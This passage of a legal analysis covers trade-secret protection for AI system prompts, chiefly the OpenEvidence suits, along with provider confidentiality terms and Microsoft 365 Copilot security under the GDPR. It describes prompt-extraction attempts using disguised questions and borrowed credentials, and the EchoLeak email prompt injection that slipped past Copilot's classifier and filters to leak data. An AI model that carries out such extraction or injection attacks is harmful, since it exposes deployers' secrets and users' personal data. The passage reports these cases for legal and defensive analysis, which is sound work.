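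Critics of the theory argue that a chatbot is meant to accept whatever a user types and try to answer, so a person who asks it about itself is using it in the ordinary way. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bloomberg Government that people compete to be the first to extract a new model's system prompt, which he called "a widely practiced form of AI reverse engineering". If he is right that this is reverse engineering, the federal statute expressly permits it. Fabio Marino, a trade-secret lawyer, thought that a user with legitimate access who extracted information "by asking the right questions" could argue that there was no misappropriation.

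Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that such a prompt is a secret. She argues that if a company releases an AI product to the public and people can easily get its instructions out, those instructions are readily ascertainable and "shouldn't really be a trade secret". Jennifer Kenedy and Jorden Rutledge, lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke writing about the Doximity suit for Law Bulletin Media (2025), report a related defence argument that parts of the prompt are public even if nobody extracts the text, because anyone who uses the chatbot can see how it formats its answers and whether it shows its sources.

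This last argument applies only to rules that are evident from the chatbot's behaviour. A prompt could also contain an order of steps or a set of worked examples that users could not reconstruct from its answers. OpenEvidence never described the text of its prompt, so it is unknown whether it contained anything like this. Grimmelmann suspected that there was little to protect. He called system prompts "a really thin layer of instructions" on top of an existing model, and thought OpenEvidence had exaggerated the damage. If a competitor could write an equally good prompt in a week, the owner would struggle to show that secrecy gave its own prompt much value.

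The critics can also argue that OpenEvidence did not protect the prompt reasonably, and its own complaint supports this argument. OpenEvidence wrote that people had publicised prompt injection as a threat to confidential information since 2022, and that models are vulnerable to it because they must be able to respond to any input. A company that knew this and still put its most valuable secrets in the prompt had accepted the risk, and had done what OWASP now advises developers not to do. OpenEvidence could reply that it had nowhere else to put them. Gershenson and Pope (2026) observe in *Trade Secrets 2026* that it could not keep the prompt in a vault, as Coca-Cola does with its formula. This reply is fair only for material that the model has to read, as with the manufacturer's method for diagnosing faults.

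The comparison with a lock fits the technology poorly, because a lock opens only for the right key, whereas a chatbot has to accept both ordinary and adversarial prompts and respond appropriately to each. OpenEvidence also sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing a technological measure, such as a digital lock, that controls access to a copyrighted work. Pathway Medical cited a 2024 US Copyright Office report, which it read as concluding that adversarial prompts are not circumvention because nothing technological distinguishes them from ordinary ones.

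A receptionist may be a closer comparison. A caller can get information from a receptionist without breaking into anything, but if the caller lies to get it, the law can still treat the lie as misrepresentation. A court would want to know whether the caller lied, whether the company had told the receptionist what to keep confidential, and whether the company knew that the receptionist tended to tell anyone who asked. By that standard, the open request for the system prompt is hard to call improper, because it contains nothing false. The question that used "medication" to mean "instruction" is closer to deceit, although the substitution was stated in the question itself. The comparison overstates the protection a chatbot provides in one respect, since a receptionist would probably notice repeated strange calls from the same person.

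In the Pathway suit, each side's best factual claim also helped the other side. If the chatbot refused every request, as Pathway said, then a motivated competitor failed dozens of times to get the prompt. That suggests the prompt was not readily ascertainable and that the model's training worked, but it also means that nobody acquired a secret. If OpenEvidence had proved that the prompt leaked within 15 minutes, it would have shown acquisition but also given Pathway evidence that the prompt was easy to get. An owner has the strongest case when its secret leaks only after unusual effort or fraud.

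However, the refusals would not have proved much about security. The requests OpenEvidence quoted were fairly crude, and Yang and colleagues got most of the commercial applications they tested to leak their prompts.

In Law Bulletin Media, Kenedy and Rutledge also ask what reasonable measures can mean when the owner cannot explain why its model gave a particular answer. This matters less than they suggest, because the owner can still measure how often the model leaks under attack, record what users ask, and remove whatever the model does not need. A court can judge those steps without knowing why a particular attack worked.

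### What a false identity changes

Borrowed credentials strengthen the owner's case on improper means, as Rutstein's misleading emails did in *Compulife*. A judge who doubted that anyone can deceive a chatbot could still accept that a user deceived OpenEvidence when registering. Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government also thought the stolen credentials might satisfy the improper-means requirement, but that courts and juries could be sceptical if a user had only asked the chatbot for its secrets.

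A defendant can argue that he used the lie to get an account, not the secret itself. The real practitioner in Florida had no right to see the system prompt either, and would presumably have gotten the same answers. Pathway Medical added that Mullie could have typed his prompts into the public version without an account.

The limits on the public version weaken this answer. At two questions a week, even 24 prompts would have taken twelve weeks, and they would have gone to a more basic model. The borrowed NPI allowed unlimited questions to the full version, which greatly helps attackers who learn from failed attempts.

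The same lie exposes a weakness in the owner's precautions. Gershenson and Pope warn that if a public identifier is enough to get a user in, defendants will say the door was "effectively unlocked". The government publishes NPIs in a searchable online register, so a valid number does not show that the person typing it is the provider it belongs to. OpenEvidence could have asked for a document, or sent a code to an address it could link to the practitioner. Either check would have cost money and put off some real doctors, and the company wanted as many doctors as possible to use its free product.

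A court might excuse a light check on those grounds if OpenEvidence had relied on it only to keep non-doctors away from a medical tool. That appears to have been its purpose, because the company said the NPI requirement was meant to ensure that registered users were genuine providers. No user was supposed to see the system prompt, and OpenEvidence depended on the model, rather than the check, to keep it hidden.

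The manufacturer with a discount formula in its assistant's prompt could require a login that confirms customers' identities. This would strengthen its legal case more than it would protect the formula, because a real customer could still extract it. But the manufacturer would know who had done it, and a competitor would have to lie to get in.

### Terms of use as a protective measure

OpenEvidence cited its terms of use as a reasonable measure, as the source of a duty that Pathway had broken, and as a contract it could enforce directly.

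Terms of use resemble confidentiality agreements, which courts regularly count in an owner's favour as reasonable measures. Gershenson and Pope cite *Allstate v. Fougere*, a 2023 decision of the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, in which confidentiality obligations and access restrictions helped to support trade-secret protection. But a confidentiality agreement normally binds someone the owner has chosen to give the secret to, as Rockwell gave drawings to its engineers. Terms of use for a public chatbot prohibit strangers, whom the owner never meant to tell, from trying something that the product may let them do.

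Hrdy gives such clauses little weight. She told Bloomberg Government that "slapping 'no reverse engineering,' on it" and then releasing the product leaves the information as easy to ascertain as before. An owner could object that a clause forbidding extraction makes extraction an improper means, so it no longer matters how easy it is.

Kenedy and Rutledge cite a decision against this, *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), in which a federal trial court in California held that breaking terms of service "does not convert reverse engineering into an improper means". The decision predates the federal Act by four years and does not bind judges in Massachusetts. Its reasoning is still persuasive, because if breaking the terms were enough, a company could turn almost anything its product reveals into a secret by adding a sentence to them. The decision does not cover fraud, however, and a competitor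 who invents an identity has done more than break a promise not to reverse engineer.

OpenEvidence said that its terms prohibited prompt injection, but the clauses it quoted do not mention it. They forbid users to impersonate anyone, to search the service with automated tools, or to try to "circumvent any protective technological measure". A defendant could use the reasons that Pathway took from the Copyright Office to dispute whether an English sentence circumvents a technological measure. OpenEvidence also claimed that the terms imposed a duty of confidentiality, but it quoted no clause that does so. Without one, it would face the same objection as the providers in the distillation disputes, because a ban on impersonation is not a duty of secrecy. Gershenson and Pope advise companies to state clear and continuing limits on what users may do with the material, including whether they may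 keep it, disclose it or train models on it.

Terms also have to bind the user. Pathway Medical argued that OpenEvidence's did not, because courts applying Massachusetts law do not enforce online terms that a user never has to accept. It pointed out that unregistered visitors were not asked to agree. This argument was weaker for Mullie than for an anonymous visitor, because he had opened an account, and OpenEvidence alleged that registering amounted to acceptance. Requiring every user to tick a box would have largely avoided the argument with little effort.

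Terms of use therefore have some value as evidence that the owner regarded the material as secret and warned users not to take it. A deployer that left them out would look careless because they are so easy to write. But they do not make extraction harder. An owner that relied only on its terms and its model would be asking a court to treat two requests for restraint as protection.

### How the suits ended

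No judge ruled on these trade-secret arguments in the Pathway suit. Doximity announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped the case on 23 October. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence did so without prejudice, so it could bring the claims again, and that it planned to press the allegations in the Doximity suit. Eight days later, OpenEvidence's lawyers told the court in California that the company had reached a settlement with Veracity. The terms were not available when Bloomberg Law reported the settlement.

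In the remaining suit, against Doximity, OpenEvidence later dropped its trade-secret claims too, according to 何 (2026), *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*, a Taiwanese news report drawing on coverage by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare. It continued with other claims, including computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at someone else's expense). Doximity's counterclaims included defamation, false advertising and unfair business practices. Judge Richard Stearns allowed both sides' claims to go forward in January 2026, according to the same report, but that decision was not a finding that either side was right.

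It is unclear why OpenEvidence dropped the trade-secret claims. It may have had no evidence that anyone had obtained the prompt. It may also have wanted to avoid describing the prompt in detail to a competitor's lawyers and having them examine how well it had protected the text. Either reason would fit the objections Pathway had raised.

In October 2026, the companies settled (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*), and 何 reports that they asked the court to permanently dismiss all claims and counterclaims. They were exchanging evidence at the time, and OpenEvidence faced a deadline to hand over important communications after a dispute about the message history in an app it used.

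After OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claims, it no longer had to prove that it had taken reasonable measures, so even a trial would probably not have settled whether putting a secret behind a model counts as reasonable protection.

### What computer-fraud and contract claims protect

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant obtained information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the access he had. The information need not be secret, so an ordinary medical answer that Pathway Medical got from the full version under someone else's NPI might count, even if Pathway never extracted the system prompt. Pathway argued that the claim failed because it had taken nothing proprietary.

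Pathway also argued that the Act does not apply to public websites, and that anyone could use OpenEvidence's site without a username or password. This argument is strong for the free version but weaker for the full version, which OpenEvidence said it reserved for registered professionals. How well OpenEvidence checked users matters less under the Act than in trade-secret law. The plaintiff must show that the defendant got past some barrier without permission, but not that the barrier was reasonable protection for anything valuable.

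Pathway cited a case that could have hurt its own defence. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms is not by itself computer fraud. But the court also found Power Ventures liable for continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. OpenEvidence sent such a letter on 19 December 2024 and alleged one intrusion after that date. A deployer that finds someone attacking its assistant therefore benefits from promptly telling them in writing to stop, because it can then more easily argue that any later access was unauthorised.

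The plaintiff must also show a loss, usually of at least $5,000. OpenEvidence said it had spent well over that on investigating and blocking accounts. Pathway replied that the Act is concerned with technological harm, such as corrupted files or a crashed system, and that blocking a competitor's account doesn't qualify. The Act's definition of loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, which favours OpenEvidence. But in 2021 the Supreme Court read the definition as focused on technological harm, which supports Pathway's argument.

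These rules leave a gap for a deployer, because a genuine doctor who logs in with her own details and asks for the system prompt has not entered without permission. The deployer would have to argue that the prompt was a separate area of the computer that she was not entitled to reach, even though the software had put the prompt and her question into a single input to the model. *Power Ventures* suggests that banning such questions in the terms of use would not be enough.

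A contract claim covers that case better. The deployer has to prove that the user accepted the terms, broke them and caused harm, but not that the prompt was secret or well guarded. The terms can forbid extraction, impersonation or building a competing product. OpenEvidence says Mullie broke them as soon as he registered with another person's NPI. Harm is harder to prove. Pathway Medical argued that an account with some inaccurate details and a conversation that "went nowhere" had not harmed OpenEvidence. If an attack fails, the deployer may be able to prove a clear breach but recover very little money.

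Both claims are easier to bring than a trade-secret claim for a deployer that relied mainly on its model, because neither requires proof of reasonable measures. But they offer less if the secret gets out. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a court add up to twice the damages when the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, whereas a contract claim usually compensates only for the loss. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a customer extracts the manufacturer's discount formula and sells it to a competitor that has never used the assistant. The competitor has made no promise to the manufacturer and entered none of its computers. Trade-secret law could reach the competitor if it had reason to know how the customer got the formula, but the manufacturer would first have to prove that it had taken reasonable measures to protect it.

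## Trinidad v. OpenAI and sharing secrets with the model's provider

A company that deploys an assistant has usually shared the assistant's confidential data with the model's provider before any user can extract it. When someone asks the manufacturer's assistant a question, software sends the question, the system prompt and the retrieved documents to the provider's computers, where the model runs. If sending a trade secret to the provider ended its secrecy, better access control or a more reliable model could not restore it.

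The risk of sharing secrets with a model's provider became widely known in 2023, when Samsung employees pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT and the company banned generative AI tools from its devices in response. In January 2026, in Trinidad v. OpenAI, a federal judge in California had to decide how sharing information with ChatGPT affects trade secret protection.

### The order in Trinidad

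Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, sued OpenAI in July 2025, with claims including copyright infringement and misappropriation of trade secrets. She said she had used ChatGPT to develop "protocols and frameworks" for giving AI systems a lasting identity, and that OpenAI had turned them into products such as ChatGPT Agent. She also said she had invented a companion device called "Soul Shard", and that OpenAI had split it into parts and commercialised them with other companies.

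In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, Judge Jon Tigar of the Northern District of California dismissed the whole case on 5 January 2026, without leave to try again. Trinidad had not alleged any reasonable measures to keep her frameworks secret, and she admitted developing them in ChatGPT. Tigar agreed with OpenAI that she must therefore have given it the information voluntarily. He quoted the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, under which an owner loses the property right by disclosing a secret to people "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information".

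The outcome in *Monsanto* depended on that obligation. Monsanto had given the US Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides to register them, and it objected when the agency wanted to use and disclose the data. Between 1972 and 1978, a federal statute let companies mark such data as trade secrets and barred the agency from disclosing them. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee for data it submitted in those years, but not for data it submitted before or after.

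In response to OpenAI, Trinidad argued that its terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output. Tigar replied that ownership was not enough, because the statute also requires the information to be secret. Trinidad also argued that she had never validly consented to OpenAI's use of her work, since the terms were a coercive contract that she could only accept or refuse as a whole. Tigar replied that she had consented to disclosure by accepting the terms, and that the information was no longer secret whether or not a court would enforce that consent.

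The second reply could also help a careful owner. If secrecy depends on what the owner did rather than on whether the contract is valid, a company that obtained a promise of confidentiality could argue that it acted reasonably even if the promise later proved unenforceable. Tigar had no reason to consider that situation.

### How far the order reaches

The order does not bind other judges, and almost any version of Trinidad's case would have failed. Tigar called it "highly improbable" that OpenAI had watched her conversations and built products from them. He also noted that judges had dismissed her similar suits against other AI companies as frivolous. Trinidad said she had published her work online, which could have ended its secrecy regardless of her use of ChatGPT, although Tigar did not rely on this.

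Trinidad did not argue, as a lawyer might have, that OpenAI owed her an implied duty of confidence or that information is not generally known just because one company knows it. She said she was using a consumer account, so Tigar did not have to consider what a business agreement would have changed.

IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) discusses the decision under the reasonable-measures requirement and treats separately whether AI tools make information generally known. If that is right, the owner loses because of how she handled the secret, even if no competitor ever learns it from the provider. A competitor sued for extracting the discount formula from the manufacturer's assistant could then argue that the manufacturer had already given the formula to a provider that owed it no duty of confidence.

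A better-prepared owner could still contest this. OpenAI doesn't state in its consumer terms that it will publish what users type, and a small firm may have trusted the service much as it trusts an ordinary email account. But the balancing test in *Rockwell* would probably go against a firm with a valuable formula, because a business account is a fairly cheap precaution.

### What the provider promises

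OpenAI offers individuals and businesses very different contracts. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individual accounts, while businesses sign a services agreement. The details below come from the May 2025 version of that agreement and from OpenAI's guidance on data retention. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, a newer version of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. In its privacy commitments to businesses, updated that month, OpenAI still promises not to train on their data by default.

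| | Individual accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | No duty in the terms | OpenAI must take reasonable measures to protect confidential information and may disclose it only in limited cases |
| Training | OpenAI may train on content unless the user opts out | OpenAI may not use content to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees |
| Retention | No fixed period in the terms | Chats remain until users delete them; Enterprise customers can set a limit of 90 days or more; OpenAI deletes content within 30 days after the contract ends, with exceptions |
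| Staff access | No need-to-know limit in the terms | Only staff and contractors who need to know and who owe equally strict confidentiality |

Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, both people and software may review individual users' content for violations. If a company builds its own assistant on OpenAI's API, OpenAI may keep its data for less time than the table suggests. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, a machine-written summary, gives a retention period of 30 days for these inputs and outputs, or longer if needed to comply with the law or prevent harm.

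Anthropic's consumer terms have moved closer to OpenAI's. *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic decided in August 2025 to train on consumers' new and resumed chats unless users switched off a setting. Existing users had until 28 September to choose. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) wrote that Anthropic's consumer privacy policy from February 2025 also let it disclose data to third parties, including regulators. These documents govern consumer accounts, so a company that buys Claude under a commercial contract has to look to that contract for protection.

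Opting out of training removes one serious danger, that a future model might reproduce the secret for a stranger, but it does not make the provider promise confidentiality. A judge who followed Tigar could therefore find that a user who opted out had still disclosed the secret to a company with no duty to protect it.

### Why a duty of confidence changes the result

If the manufacturer uses a business account, it shares its secret with a provider whose help it needs after obtaining a promise to protect it, roughly as Rockwell did with its outside machine shops. The sentence that Tigar took from *Monsanto* no longer applies, because the provider has an obligation of confidence. The agreement is also evidence of reasonable measures.

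If the provider broke its promise and passed the formula to a competitor, that breach would count as improper means. The manufacturer could then sue the provider, and also the competitor if it had reason to know of the breach. A user under the consumer terms would have much more trouble showing that OpenAI was wrong to use her content to develop its services, because she agreed to that use unless she opted out of training.

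The details of the agreement still need checking. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, expressly included customer content in its definition of confidential information and continued the confidentiality duties after the contract ended. The May 2025 agreement lists the clauses that survive termination, and the confidentiality clause is not among them. OpenAI must still delete most content within 30 days, which limits the practical risk, but an owner whose formula will stay valuable for ten years would want the duty to last that long.

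Compensation may also be small. The May 2025 agreement caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If the manufacturer pays $50,000 a year and an ordinary mistake at OpenAI exposes a formula worth $1 million, the manufacturer could recover at most $50,000 under the agreement. The confidentiality clause is still worth having, because it helps preserve the formula's trade-secret protection against everyone else.

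The provider may also pass data on to other companies. OpenAI's agreement lets it use subcontractors, and its *Data Processing Addendum*, which covers personal data, gives it general permission to use other processors. Under the agreement, contractors who receive confidential information must be bound by confidentiality duties at least as strict as OpenAI's own. The addendum lets customers audit OpenAI's handling of the data up to once a year at their own expense, though in some cases OpenAI may supply a summary of its own audits instead.

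None of this protects a secret that an employee pastes into a personal account, because courts will then look to the consumer terms. A company with a business account still needs a rule against using personal accounts for confidential work, and a way to enforce it. The provider's promise also doesn't bind the people who question the assistant, so the manufacturer could have an excellent contract with OpenAI and still lose its formula to any customer who asked for it.

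### Why the privilege rulings do not settle the question

Two rulings from February 2026 addressed the related question of whether people who discuss their legal disputes with a chatbot can keep those conversations from the other side. The judges applied two different protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit.

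Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to work out possible defences. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, and Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered them. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the privilege claim. Rakoff also found that Heppner had not consulted Claude for legal advice, though he thought this a closer question. The work-product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to prepare the documents, which did not reflect their strategy.

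Only one of Rakoff's grounds bears directly on trade secrets. He held that the conversations were not confidential, partly because Heppner had shared them with an outside company and partly because Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect, train on and disclose them. The second reason would not have applied if the terms had required confidentiality. The law firm Venable argues in *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) that commentators overstate the decision when they read it to mean that anyone who uses AI in a legal matter automatically loses privilege.

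Rakoff may also have overstated how freely Anthropic could train on chats under the February 2025 policy. In August 2025, Anthropic presented training on consumer chats as a change, which suggests that the earlier policy had allowed less of it. But his conclusion also rested on the broad rights to disclose data that Anthropic reserved in the policy. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and object that its reasoning would take privilege away from a defendant who needed an AI translator. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling.

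A week before Rakoff published his opinion, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) protected a litigant's use of ChatGPT in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* Sohyon Warner was representing herself against the fuel-pump maker Gilbarco, which demanded all her documents about AI tools and the lawsuit. Patti refused to make her hand them over. Sharing material ends work-product protection only if it gives the material to an adversary or makes an adversary likely to get it, and he held that using ChatGPT did neither. He added that such programs are "tools, not persons", although people may be running them.

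The two judges disagreed less than their results suggest. As McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out, Patti did not address attorney-client privilege, and under the cases he cited, that privilege is much easier to lose than work-product protection. The judges did disagree over whether a person's own preparation for a lawsuit counts as work product when no lawyer asked for it.

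Trade-secret law treats sharing differently from both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. Judges read the privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence out of court, and telling an outsider usually ends it. A trade-secret owner may share the secret with suppliers and contractors, as long as they have a duty to keep it confidential. *Heppner* therefore gives little reason to think that a company with a proper business agreement has lost its secrets. *Warner* also does little to help an owner who used a consumer account, because it concerns work product, which can survive disclosure to a neutral outsider with no duty of confidence. In *Trinidad*, the same kind of disclosure defeated the trade-secret claim.

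Tigar treated typing information into OpenAI's program as giving it to OpenAI. His view fits hosted services better than Patti's remark about tools, because the provider receives and can store the text. An owner might still cite Patti to argue that typing into a program discloses nothing to anybody, and that would be accurate for a model that the manufacturer ran on its own computers, where no outside provider would receive the formula.

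Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, came closer to saying which contract terms are good enough. Archie Morgan, who was suing his former employer without a lawyer, had apparently put the company's confidential documents into an AI tool. Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, accepted that routing information through an outside company does not forfeit all privacy, and gave Gmail as an example. But she barred both sides from entering confidential material, a category that included trade secrets, into any AI system unless a contract:

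- prohibited the provider from storing or using the material to train or improve its model;
- prohibited disclosure to third parties, except those essential to the service and under equally protective duties; and
- let the user have the material deleted on request.

Anyone relying on such a contract had to keep written documentation of it. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that this would exclude most free and cheap AI tools and that an individual might not be able to get or afford a qualifying account.

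Her order governs documents exchanged in one lawsuit and does not interpret the trade-secret statute, but companies can use its conditions as a checklist. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement largely meets the first two. On the third, OpenAI promises deletion after the contract ends, and under its guidance users can delete chats earlier. A cautious customer would still want the contract itself to include a right to deletion on request. Other judges may be stricter. According to the law firm Fredrikson, a federal court in Minnesota barred parties in a 2025 case from giving confidential data to any generative AI platform, with no exception for business accounts.

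### Japan's guidelines

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has directly but briefly addressed sharing secrets with a model's provider. Its *Management Guidelines for Trade Secrets* (2003, last revised 31 March 2025) describe the minimum a company must do for its information to qualify as a trade secret in Japan, but they do not bind courts. The central requirement is "secrecy management", meaning steps that let employees easily recognise what the company intends to keep secret.

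In a footnote on generative AI, METI warns that a company's secrecy management "may be denied" if the company gives the information to an outside party such as an AI provider. METI also accepts that a company can keep trade secrets with an external cloud service, sometimes with little more than passwords or a rule against leaks. It does not explain why an AI provider would be riskier than a cloud host.

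The likely reason is training. Makoto Hattori and three colleagues, Japanese lawyers writing in the same guide as Gershenson and Pope, read the warning as applying when an external AI service trains on what the company enters. METI's preceding footnote supports their reading, because the kind of case it describes is the use of information as training data. On that reading, a business agreement that excludes training would remove much of the risk in Japan.

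METI is more lenient than Tigar when a company shares secrets without a promise of confidentiality. It advises companies to sign confidentiality agreements before sharing secrets with trading partners, but it does not treat sharing without one as an immediate failure of secrecy management. This is because METI focuses on what the company's own employees understand, and a company can make its intentions clear to them even if it didn't sign an agreement with a supplier.

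The guidelines also cover secrets that an AI system outputs inside the company. Suppose the manufacturer's engineering division puts its confidential fault-diagnosis method into an AI system, which later outputs the method to the sales division. METI considers that this alone does not end protection if engineering still manages the method as secret. But METI warns that continuous, widely known carelessness in one division can weaken another division's claim if its employees stop recognising the information as secret. An assistant that regularly gave the method to anyone in sales who asked could eventually have that effect.

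## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the GDPR's security duty

A confidentiality agreement with the provider does not stop an outsider from emailing malicious instructions to an employee's AI assistant, or guarantee that the provider's software works. Microsoft 365 Copilot has had both problems. Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails, chats and files. Microsoft designed it to retrieve only what the person asking may already open, so it has much of the access control that security agencies recommend. Its failures help show what else an organisation needs when the files describe patients or staff.

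### EchoLeak and its successors

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The email contained instructions that looked like ordinary business correspondence, and sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question about work. If the retrieval software then fetched the email along with internal material, the instructions could make Copilot include sensitive details from that material in its answer, formatted so that the employee's own software would send them to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

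Anything Copilot had retrieved for the answer was at risk, and it could retrieve any email or file the employee could open. The attack got past Microsoft's three safeguards: a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and browser rules limiting which sites could receive a request. Copilot's permission check did not fail, because the employee was entitled to read both the email and the internal files. But the check covered only the employee, even though an outsider had written part of the model's input. Bhatt and colleagues' proposal to check the permissions of everyone in an exchange is meant for this situation.

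Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft that January, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May. The details became public on 11 June 2025 under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's cyber-security institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything. Employees could hardly have checked whether it had been exploited, because a successful attack would have looked like a broken image or link.

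Microsoft closed that route, but researchers have kept finding others, because a model still cannot reliably separate instructions from data. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) records a flaw, found by the security firm Varonis, that let an attacker steal emails and authentication codes with a crafted link. In December 2026, Cato AI Labs described three more attacks that began with an unopened email. Microsoft had fixed the flaws behind all three between 17 September and 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), and Cato knew of no victims. Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) reports that the same team had exposed a similar flaw earlier, and quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has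 been made."

### The confidential-label fault

The fault of early 2026 involved no attacker. Organisations that use Microsoft 365 can put a sensitivity label such as "confidential" on an email and write data loss prevention policies, which are rules in ordinary software that block certain uses of labelled material. One such policy is meant to stop Copilot from using confidential emails.

On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising these emails anyway if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and blamed "a code issue", according to TechInformed. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes Microsoft's notice to customers as saying that labelled emails "are being incorrectly processed". The fault did not affect inboxes, but a sent reply often includes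 the message it answers, so Copilot could presumably read some incoming mail as well.

Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* reports that Microsoft began deploying a fix in stages on 10 February. The fault therefore lasted at least twenty days after the first complaints. By 20 February, Microsoft said it had dealt with the cause and that the fix had reached most of the affected customers. It did not disclose how many organisations or emails the fault had affected, or when the faulty code went into use. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* reports that Britain's National Health Service was among the organisations that noticed the fault.

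Microsoft said that nobody saw anything they could not already access, according to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*. This is plausible, because Copilot was reading the user's own folders. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) states that the fault led to privacy breaches, but the statement comes from an AI-generated summary that names no victim. Harm could still have followed later, for example if an employee pasted a Copilot summary into a report for colleagues and the confidential label did not go with it.

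The control that failed here was ordinary software, which engineers could correct. The model had no part in deciding whether to respect the label.

Even when the software worked as Microsoft intended, the labels also did not keep files away from Copilot everywhere. *Outlook Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential E-mails* quotes a warning in Microsoft's documentation that material excluded from Copilot in certain Office programs "remains available to Microsoft 365 Copilot for other scenarios". In February 2026, Microsoft announced that its policies would start blocking Copilot from labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a customer stored them, including on employees' own machines. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) gives mid-April as the start date.

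### Permissions that were already too broad

Copilot can also disclose confidential files when it is working correctly. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, explains that Copilot shows employees only what they have permission to view, but many have permission to view far more than anyone intended. The industry calls this over-sharing. Someone may have shared a site with the whole company, created a public link, or added a group to a folder years ago and never reviewed it. Microsoft calls over-sharing one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot, and publishes a plan for dealing with it.

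Before such assistants, these mistakes often did little damage, because an employee had to know that the file existed or spend hours looking for it. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that permission systems relied on this friction to deter curious people, and that AI agents "don't get frustrated or tired". Even if an employee isn't curious and only asks for help with next year's goals, the retrieval software may select a redundancy plan because it is relevant to her question.

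Bargury says his company, Zenity, has seen many cases of agents revealing material to employees who should not have had it. He gives no figures, and Zenity sells products that monitor agents. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it would expose confidential data. The survey also comes from a vendor, CoreView, and it did not measure actual leaks.

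Microsoft cannot fix over-sharing alone, unlike the two faults, because it does not know who in an organisation should see what. The organisation has to review its permissions, remove links that are open to everyone, and keep some sites out of Copilot's search.

### A European hospital as controller

Suppose a hospital in the European Union gives Copilot to its 4,000 staff. Their mailboxes and shared folders contain patients' referral letters, test results and complaints, as well as staff sickness records. The hospital is the controller because it decides what to use Copilot for, and Microsoft is its processor.

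Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR requires the hospital to process personal data in a way that ensures appropriate security, including protection against "unauthorised or unlawful processing". This duty goes beyond preventing leaks to outsiders. It would cover an attack like EchoLeak that took patients' letters, and also a ward clerk's discovery of a colleague's sickness record. It could cover the label fault too, even if no new person read the emails, because Copilot would have processed data that the hospital had barred it from processing. Article 5(2) also requires the hospital to be able to show that it complied.

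Article 25 requires the controller to build data protection into a system, both when choosing it and while running it. By default, the system should use and make accessible only the personal data that each purpose needs. A folder of patients' letters that all 4,000 staff can search is hard to reconcile with this, whether or not Copilot ever retrieves a letter. The folder may have been shared too widely for years, but the hospital has to deal with that when it decides to connect an assistant to the folder.

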